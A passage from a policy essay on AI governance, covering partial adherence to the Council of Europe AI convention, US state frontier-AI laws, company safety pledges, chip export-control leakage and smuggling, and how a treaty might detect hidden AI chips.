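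The Council of Europe's AI convention avoided this problem because the EU had already passed its AI Act. Once the EU has common rules on a subject, its members can no longer make their own treaties that might affect those rules. When the convention opened for signature, the EU signed for its 27 members, and none of them signed separately. The EU's ratification binds them all.

If EU countries continue to let the EU act for them, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states can come only from the 19 members outside the EU.

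### The convention's choice on companies

The AI convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's main principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks those companies create. The party must state its choice in a formal declaration, which it can change at any time. This option was a compromise with the American delegation, which had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies.

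The convention's text openly permits this kind of partial adherence. If Arvenia ratified, it could hold its police to the convention's rules on transparency and remedies, and leave its AI developers under existing consumer law and a voluntary code. It would have to argue that these measures met the convention's purpose, but the argument would probably succeed because the word "appropriate" is loose. The EU can choose the stricter option with little extra effort because the AI Act already regulates companies.

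The option probably brought in signatories that would otherwise have stayed away. It also makes the convention weaker for the most advanced AI, because private companies build nearly all of it. The public declarations at least let other parties see how much each government has committed to. They would be more useful if every party had to name the laws it relied on and report how often it enforced them.

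A federal state can also limit its commitment by territory. Under Article 33, it may apply the convention to its central government and leave its constituent states to act within their own powers, though it must recommend the convention to them. This is the only reservation the convention allows.

### What an American state can promise

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any agreement or compact with a foreign power. Courts have allowed looser arrangements. California linked its carbon permit market to Quebec's in 2014, and when the Trump administration sued in 2019, a federal court ruled for California. A state could probably agree on a common format for AI incident reports with Britain or Japan in the same way, as long as neither side treated the agreement as binding.

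A state can do much more within its own borders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which builds on the Californian law, requires reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

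These laws partly fill the gap behind the US–China incident channel. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, so an official who calls Beijing might know what happened. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety plan, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer can revise its plan if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, and the risk of a fine may lead it to promise less.

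State laws can't replace a national commitment. States do not control chip exports, cannot make binding agreements with China or any other government to limit AI, and have no right to inspect a federal laboratory. Congress could override both laws with a single statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a foreign government would be unwise to treat California's rules as a lasting US commitment.

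### Companies that sign for themselves

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

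Both companies are still bound by the AI Act, which applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. xAI has to show by means other than the code that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do so for all of its obligations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Partial adherence does limited harm here because the code is a convenient way to meet duties that providers have anyway.

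American companies' promises are usually not backed by such a law. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

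A company has reason to want this condition, because if it pauses while a less careful rival catches up, it loses revenue and influence and the dangerous system still gets built. But if every company adopted the same condition, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, so at most one would pause at a time, and none would in a close race. A leader six months ahead could pause for less than six months before its own policy allowed it to resume. It would also have to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

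A promise to pause if the others do would work better, because two evenly matched companies could both keep it. Each would need evidence that the other had stopped, which outside evaluators working inside the companies could help provide. Anthropic committed to such embedded evaluators in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that statement did not commit xAI to anything.

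One company's promise drew in its closest competitor within days, so going first can have an effect. A joint agreement between rivals to slow down would be harder, because it could break American antitrust law, which restricts deals among competitors to limit output. Companies would probably need an exemption or a government rule before they could safely promise each other a pause.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026). Meta signed it after refusing the EU code, which suggests that companies are more willing to sign when a breach has no legal consequence. Similarly, more governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement than the San Francisco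 Declaration.

### Does the activity move elsewhere?

The main advantages of letting units join separately are that a willing state or company doesn't have to wait for a reluctant one, and that others can see how its rules work before they copy them. California's limits on car exhaust are the usual American example. Federal law lets other states adopt them, and more than a dozen have. But such progress can be fragile. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the permission for California's newest car rules, and California sued the same day.

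The objection is that the activity may move to a member or company that stayed out. Several north-eastern American states have capped carbon emissions from power stations since 2009, while neighbouring Pennsylvania and Ohio did not. *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal-fired generation fell in the capped states and gas-fired generation rose in the region around them. Some of the emissions reduction remained because gas is cleaner than coal. A training ban would keep no such partial benefit if training moved, since a forbidden model is equally dangerous wherever a company trains it.

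AI training can move even more easily than electricity generation, because researchers in San Francisco can run a job in a Texan data centre. If California limited training only in buildings on its own territory, companies would rent chips elsewhere. A rule that applies to anyone selling in California is harder to avoid. A company that earns $2 billion a year from Californian customers would pay $20 million for an outside audit to keep them. But if California closed its market to any company that had trained a certain model anywhere, and the model was worth $10 billion elsewhere, the company would probably stop selling there.

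Even then, the company might give up only one product. Meta still built its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but withheld some of them from the EU in 2024, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

Letting bloc members or single companies join separately is a good way to spread reporting rules, audits and whistleblower protection, but a poor way to stop a dangerous training run. Those measures cost little compared with the value of access to a large market, and they have some value even if only a few members or companies adopt them. A single company could make a useful promise to pause if it were far enough ahead. If several companies were at the frontier, they would have to pause together, and their researchers could still leave for a company that had promised nothing.

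## How far does one leaking country weaken chip export controls?

A buyer who cannot get a chip from one country can try another, much as a company can move a training run to a state with looser rules. Leakage occurs when controlled goods or services reach the target of the controls through a country that applies the controls badly or not at all. The best-known case, from the Cold War, involved eight machine tools.

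### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

From 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. By 1987 it had 16 members, according to the Reagan Library (1987). They agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement that was not based on a treaty and had no penalty for members that ignored it.

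In 1981, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines to a Soviet trade organisation for $17.4 million. The two-storey machines could shape ship propellers 30 feet across, cutting along nine axes at once to make the blades smoother and submarines quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second sale, for $10.7 million, of four smaller machines that Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling equipment.

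CoCom banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes. Both companies told their governments that the first machines had only two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad, but the machines went to a shipyard. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install them, and the licensing officials noticed nothing. According to Wrubel, Norway had six people overseeing export licences and Japan's trade ministry had 34 inspectors, compared with 488 officials in the American licensing office.

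Officials gave conflicting accounts of how the deal was discovered. Japanese officials said a manager at the small trading firm that arranged it had demanded money for his silence and written to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. The deal became public in spring 1987.

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion to restore its ability to track submarines. The lower figure is nearly 900 times what the eight machines cost. But nobody established how much of the improvement came from the machines. American officials contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.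 Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, according to the same newspaper's *Toshiba*. King's College London collected damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed a stricter export law. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. A Tokyo court gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company about $15,700. It convicted them only for later supplying parts and software, because it was too late to prosecute the sale of the machines. The United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, until December 1991, according to the Federal Register (1996).

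CoCom survived the affair and enforcement improved in both countries, partly because neither government had chosen to defect. Their companies had deceived them, although Japanese newspapers suggested that some trade ministry staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules. A government that wanted the sales to continue would have been much harder to bring into compliance.

### How a controlled chip gets through

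The Soviet buyers had to move the machines physically, and this is still one way to get AI chips. Suppose a distributor in Arvenia orders 1,000 advanced chips for a local data centre and then ships them to China. The American exporter has a valid order from a permitted country, and Arvenia may have no law against the onward sale. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers hid the departure of real Nvidia servers by using hairdryers to move their serial-number labels to dummy machines.

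Trade statistics are a poor guide to such shipments. Nvidia booked 22 per cent of its global revenue in Singapore, but data centres there use only about 1 per cent of its chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. The gap therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it means investigators have to trace each shipment.

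A buyer can also turn to a rival supplier that may be acting legally. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers cannot maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. A Chinese factory can therefore keep using machines that its supplier might no longer be allowed to sell it.

A Chinese company can also use chips without moving them, by renting time in a Malaysian data centre, sending its training data over the internet and downloading the finished model. American rules allowed this until November 2026, because they covered shipments of chips but not access to them. More customs officers would make no difference here, since no chip crosses a border after the data centre opens.

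### How quickly does a leak erode a control?

Suppose that a Chinese developer wants 400,000 chips and could buy 100,000 a month if there were no controls. It would have them all in four months. With controls, it depends on whatever share of that monthly supply still gets through:

| Share that gets through | Months to collect 400,000 chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 76 months |
| 10% | 40 | 36 months |
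| 25% | 16 | 12 months |
| 50% | 8 | 4 months |
| 100% | 4 | None |

The first leaks do the most damage. An increase in leakage from 5 to 10 per cent shortens the delay by 40 months, whereas an increase from 25 to 50 per cent shortens it by only eight. A country that lets through a small share of the trade can therefore shorten the delay a great deal if every other country is strict, but very little if the controls already leak heavily.

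The share of supply outside the controls can understate how much gets through, because outside suppliers can expand. If they had 10 per cent of the buyer's market and then doubled their sales to it, 20 per cent would get through. If they had half the market and could double their sales, the control would only move the business to them. Such expansion is difficult for the most advanced AI chips because so few companies can design or make them. Resale and remote access are therefore the larger worries for chips, while rival suppliers matter more for chipmaking machines.

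Smugglers also charge extra for the risk they take. A developer with $3 billion could buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, but only about 67,000 if smugglers charged 50% more. So export controls can reduce how many chips a developer can buy, even if it can always find a seller.

### What has reached China?

No official count of smuggled chips exists. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the think tank had to rely on public evidence about an illegal trade. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of that range and one of China's main sources of computing power at the high end.

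Individual cases provide only limited evidence. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. That would be roughly 150,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by the MIRI draft treaty. Investigators have examined whether Megaspeed diverted any of them to China, which the company denies. The purchases limit how many chips it could have diverted from those orders, but they don't show that it diverted any.

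In late November 2026, the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that effectively blocks future chip shipments to it, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. In March, American prosecutors had also charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro.

Legal sales may be much larger than smuggling. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported in the same article. That six-month total is more than six times the median smuggling estimate for all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different years and different mixtures of chips, and approved chips may not be delivered. Beijing discouraged companies from buying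 an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, and could do so again to help its own chipmakers.

Chinese production is growing too. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Each Huawei chip is slower than Nvidia's best, so a simple count overstates their contribution.

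Remote access to chips abroad may matter more than smuggled hardware. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, thinks remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These projections came before Washington acted against remote access.

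### The American rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement was due to start on 19 November, according to Singh. The department said these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Singapore was not exempted, even though it belonged to the inner circle of Pax Silica and had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the announcement.

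Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if they report their shipments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep supplying their own data centres in Singapore, while a Singaporean company that wants to own its chips needs a licence. Washington has a reasonable security argument, because it can inspect an American company's records and punish the company at home. But the exemption favours American cloud companies over their local competitors. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, expects difficulties for telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own hardware. Organisations that rent from an American cloud company will be less affected.

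Officials will decide each application separately and consider how well the country's own export controls work, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. This gives the five governments a reason to tighten enforcement, but unlike the withdrawn chip tiers, the rule doesn't guarantee them a particular number of chips for doing so.

The other half of the rule covers remote access to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips. The rule sets this limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 counts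 as about 16,000 units.

A data centre with 750 H100s would be far too small for a company trying to match the largest American training runs. But at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A data centre of this size could therefore matter little to efforts to slow China's AI industry and still be large enough to break a strict training ban.

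The limit also covers linked data centres, to stop operators splitting one large cluster into several small ones. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Washington may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

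Smugglers could respond to the five-country list by moving to a sixth country. The worldwide limit on remote access is harder to avoid this way, but it depends on data centres identifying their customers correctly, and a Chinese developer could try to rent through a company whose owners appeared to have no connection to China.

Washington was slow to close this route. By July 2025, soon after it dropped the chip tiers, it was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*, but it issued none for another sixteen months. Meanwhile, data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies, which was legal until the new rule, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules targeting Singapore Malaysia Indonesia Thailand*. Shortly before the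 rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad, much as countries tested nuclear weapons before the test-ban treaty.

Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that used the country to evade them, and would help American officials check companies there. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres should comply. Both governments have a lot to lose, since Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

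*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the rule did not disrupt the Shenzhen summit, where Xi spoke of managing differences and both leaders emphasised their good relations. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### When one member blocks the rest

A country can also weaken export controls by blocking additions to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, maintains common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Russia, but not China. Members change the lists by consensus, so any one of them can stop an addition.

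Western governments say Russia has blocked most additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Removing items also requires consensus, so Russia can't undo existing controls by itself. The damage is therefore small at first, but it grows as new technology appears that the lists don't cover.

CoCom's unanimity rule could also put a country that followed it at a disadvantage to one that ignored it. Wrubel recounts that in 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then asked CoCom for an exception because similar presses were available from France. French companies had sold theirs without asking CoCom, but the French government never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American request and the United States lost the sale to France.

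Like-minded governments have bypassed the Wassenaar deadlock by adopting export controls outside it. The Netherlands and Japan did this for chip-making machines in 2023. In 2024, several governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, put matching controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology into their national laws. The United States added its own that September and let exporters ship many of these goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. The EU added similar items to its common list in 2025.

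Chip export controls work without every country as long as the participating countries control the important technology. Russia's absence does little to weaken them because Russia doesn't make advanced chips. If the Netherlands refused to join, other countries couldn't make up for its absence, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the EUV lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

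### Can Washington make its allies match?

Some members of Congress don't want to wait for allies to agree, and in April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban selling anyone in China immersion lithography machines, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light. These are less advanced than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands already keeps out of China. But SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses immersion machines to make fairly advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China has no domestic equivalent for volume production.

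The bill would also restrict repairs, spare parts and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If negotiations failed, the Commerce Department would apply American restrictions to foreign companies' equipment, possibly by extending a rule under which the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

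If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one in late August. Chinese factories could spend those months buying spare parts.

The Dutch government is lobbying against the bill, which its sponsors hope to attach to the annual defence act. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's controls did not leak. The bill's supporters count ASML's maintenance of machines in China as a leak because American companies are not allowed to do that work, but from Šefčovič's point of view it is not a leak because Dutch law permits it.

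ASML also has revenue at stake, as it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would make China develop competing machines sooner. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but tighter restrictions would help Chinese toolmakers by guaranteeing them a domestic market.

CoCom members had a similar quarrel. Only the United States controlled what other countries did with its goods after buying them, and some allies saw this as an attack on their sovereignty. In 1987, the Reagan administration opposed sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg partly because it feared that punishing allies' companies would make those allies less willing to take part in CoCom. The MATCH Act carries the same risk on a larger scale, since the Netherlands has far more control over the supply of lithography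 machines than Norway had over machine tools. Threatening to pass the bill might still be useful if it persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict maintenance themselves.

### Do leaky controls still slow a buyer down?

Sceptics of chip controls can point to plenty of evidence that the chips get through. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, in a social media post that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China. The claim needs confirmation, but if true, it would be easier to explain now that the scale of overseas chip rental is known. Sceptics also argue that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so even a successful delay may not last.

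Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies behave as if the controls hurt them. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies would also have little reason to pay smugglers or train models in Malaysia if they could get equally good chips at home.

The figures support a moderate effect. Suppose remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power, and the total doubles every year. If the November rule closed that route completely and nothing replaced it, China would fall back to the level it had about five months earlier. If remote access supplied a third, the setback would be about seven months. These delays are useful in a field that changes quickly, but they would not keep China out of advanced AI. Rentals from exempt or undetected data centres and more domestic chips would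 shorten them.

Licensed chip sales to China are much larger than smuggled ones and could cancel the effect of export controls altogether. Washington cannot reasonably blame Singapore for most of the leakage while Washington itself approves the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China. Closing the smuggling routes would still help, because smugglers can supply military buyers that would never get a licence and can bring in more advanced chips than Washington has agreed to sell.

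A single leaking country such as Singapore or Malaysia can shorten by months the delay that chip export controls cause. If either stopped leaking, traders could move some of their shipments through another country. The Netherlands could undo the controls on lithography almost alone.

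## Do secret commitments and secret breaches undermine the rest?

The Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines came from a deal with the United States whose terms none of the three governments published. Secret commitments like this one mostly deprive other states of information, since the state that made the promise still restrains itself. A secret breach can do far more harm, because the other states go on restraining themselves while the violator gets ahead.

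### The unpublished deal of January 2023

Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached the deal in Washington on 27 January 2023. Journalists reported it the same day, but no government released a text. The United States had already restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and wanted Dutch and Japanese companies to face similar limits. The Dutch and Japanese promises became visible only when each government wrote national rules:

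| Country | Rules announced | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022, extended 17 October 2023 | October 2022, extension from 17 November 2023 |
| Japan | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 8 March 2023, in detail on 30 June | 1 September 2023 |

Chinese chipmakers therefore had almost six months to buy Japanese machines before the rules began, and just over seven months to buy Dutch ones. Some Dutch sales continued longer, because the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship certain advanced immersion machines until the end of 2023. The government withdrew part of one licence shortly before then, affecting a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

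China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, then fell to 39 per cent in the fourth, according to TrendForce's *Despite U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions, ASML Reports Doubling of Revenue Share* (2024). Its share for the whole year was 29 per cent, about double the 14 per cent of 2022, Malay Mail (2024) reported. The value of China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rose 1,050 per cent in the year to November 2023, according to the trade news site Evertiq, citing the South China Morning Post.

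Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML was also filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected the controls to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its sales to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). Most of what Chinese factories bought would therefore probably have stayed legal.

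The three governments could have prevented a rush by Chinese buyers if they had kept the deal secret until their rules took effect. But the news leaked at once and the rules took months to write, so the buyers had plenty of warning. Other countries that supply the chip industry, such as Germany and South Korea, still didn't know what they would have to match.

Even the published rules left out an important part of the policy. They listed the machines that needed a licence but didn't specify which applications a government would refuse. ASML knew more about Dutch export policy than the Dutch public did. Export Compliance Daily reports that Dassen told investors the American and Dutch governments had informed ASML during 2023 that it would not get certain licences.

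### Why would a state hide a promise?

A government may keep a commitment quiet because it fears retaliation. Neither the Dutch letter to parliament in March 2023 nor the Japanese announcement that month named China, an important customer for both countries' toolmakers. China announced its controls on gallium and germanium on 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its detailed rules. If this was retaliation, keeping quiet had only delayed it, because the governments eventually had to tell companies which machines needed a licence.

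A government may also keep a commitment secret to avoid looking weak at home. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy privately promised the Soviet Union that he would remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey. He kept the promise secret because Americans and NATO allies might have seen it as a concession under threat. The secret promise worked because the Soviet Union, which had to rely on it, could see whether the missiles left. People who didn't know about the promise wrongly concluded that Kennedy had won by standing firm.

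States that don't know about a promise cannot rely on it. In the earlier invented example of a ban among ten states, complying made sense for a government only if it saw more than a 25 per cent chance that all nine others would comply. Suppose eight of the nine have promised publicly, and each seems 95 per cent likely to keep its word. The ninth has promised in secret and will certainly comply, but the deciding government thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will. The government therefore puts the chance that all nine will comply at 13 per cent and breaks the ban. If the ninth state had promised publicly and seemed as reliable as the others, the estimate would have been 63 per cent.

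A secret promise is also hard to enforce. The Dutch cabinet that made the 2023 deal resigned that July, before its rules took effect. Later cabinets kept the controls, but nobody outside the three governments can check whether the deal covered the repair of machines already in China. Washington and The Hague are now arguing about those repairs, and neither supporters of the MATCH Act nor the Dutch can show whether the Netherlands made a promise about them.

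Governments can often publish a promise and keep its sensitive details secret. The 1991 START I treaty publicly limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, but Scher and colleagues note that the two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons under a classified agreement. An AI treaty could publish its limit on training and keep the addresses of military data centres confidential. The 2023 deal would have been little weaker if the three governments had published a list of machines and starting dates and kept their intelligence about Chinese factories secret.

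### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, but it was also expanding a secret germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

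The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspection body. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could inspect the plant.

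Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect. In 1994, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections could have exposed dishonest officials and also reassured honest ones on both sides.

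The convention survived the breach. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not restart its programme when its suspicions grew. A government that relied on a ban on superintelligence might have no comparable protection if it learned about a secret project 17 years late.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required all production to end by 2010, apart from small exemptions. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25 per cent, higher than in 2002–2012.

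Scientists could tell that someone was probably making the gas again, but not exactly where. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using it. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. They put the rise there at about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The source of the rest is still uncertain, partly because monitoring stations leave much of the world uncovered.

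The first published warning came about five years after the increase began, and locating the main source took another year. The response was quicker, with global emissions falling by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, according to a 2021 study led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University. Most of the remaining harm will come from foam in buildings, which was made during the breach and will release its gas for decades.

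The CFC-11 breach was easier to deal with than the Soviet one for two reasons. Measuring stations outside China detected the gas, so nobody needed the Chinese government's permission to look for it. The culprits also appear to have been companies looking for a cheap chemical, and once the evidence was public, the government had good reason to act against them. It inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Because the harm from CFC-11 builds up gradually, the other parties' cuts kept nearly all their value while scientists investigated.

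### How could anyone find hidden AI chips?

An AI training run releases no distinctive gas, though it uses electricity and gives off heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide treaty verification into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number needed for a forbidden run falls.

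Scher and colleagues rated the methods that foreign governments could use in this search. The numbers below are the smallest groups of chips, in H100-equivalents, for which they expect each method to help:

| Method | Very useful down to | Somewhat useful down to |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitoring of electrical power | 10,000 | – |
| Inspections | 100 | 16 |
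| Chip sales and supply records | 16 | – |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | – |
| Interviews and spies | – | 16 |

These are the drafters' own judgements, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide.

Satellites and power meters are the least intrusive methods, and they work well for large data centres, whose heat and substations are easy to spot. An owner could bury the power line, but satellite images would probably show the digging. If a supposed aluminium smelter stopped making aluminium but kept using as much power, inspectors would have reason to inspect the site.

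These methods work poorly for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide such a site if it already had the chips. About 500 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. The amount of computation chips can do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a secret site that needed 6 megawatts today would need only about 1.5 for the same computation in three years.

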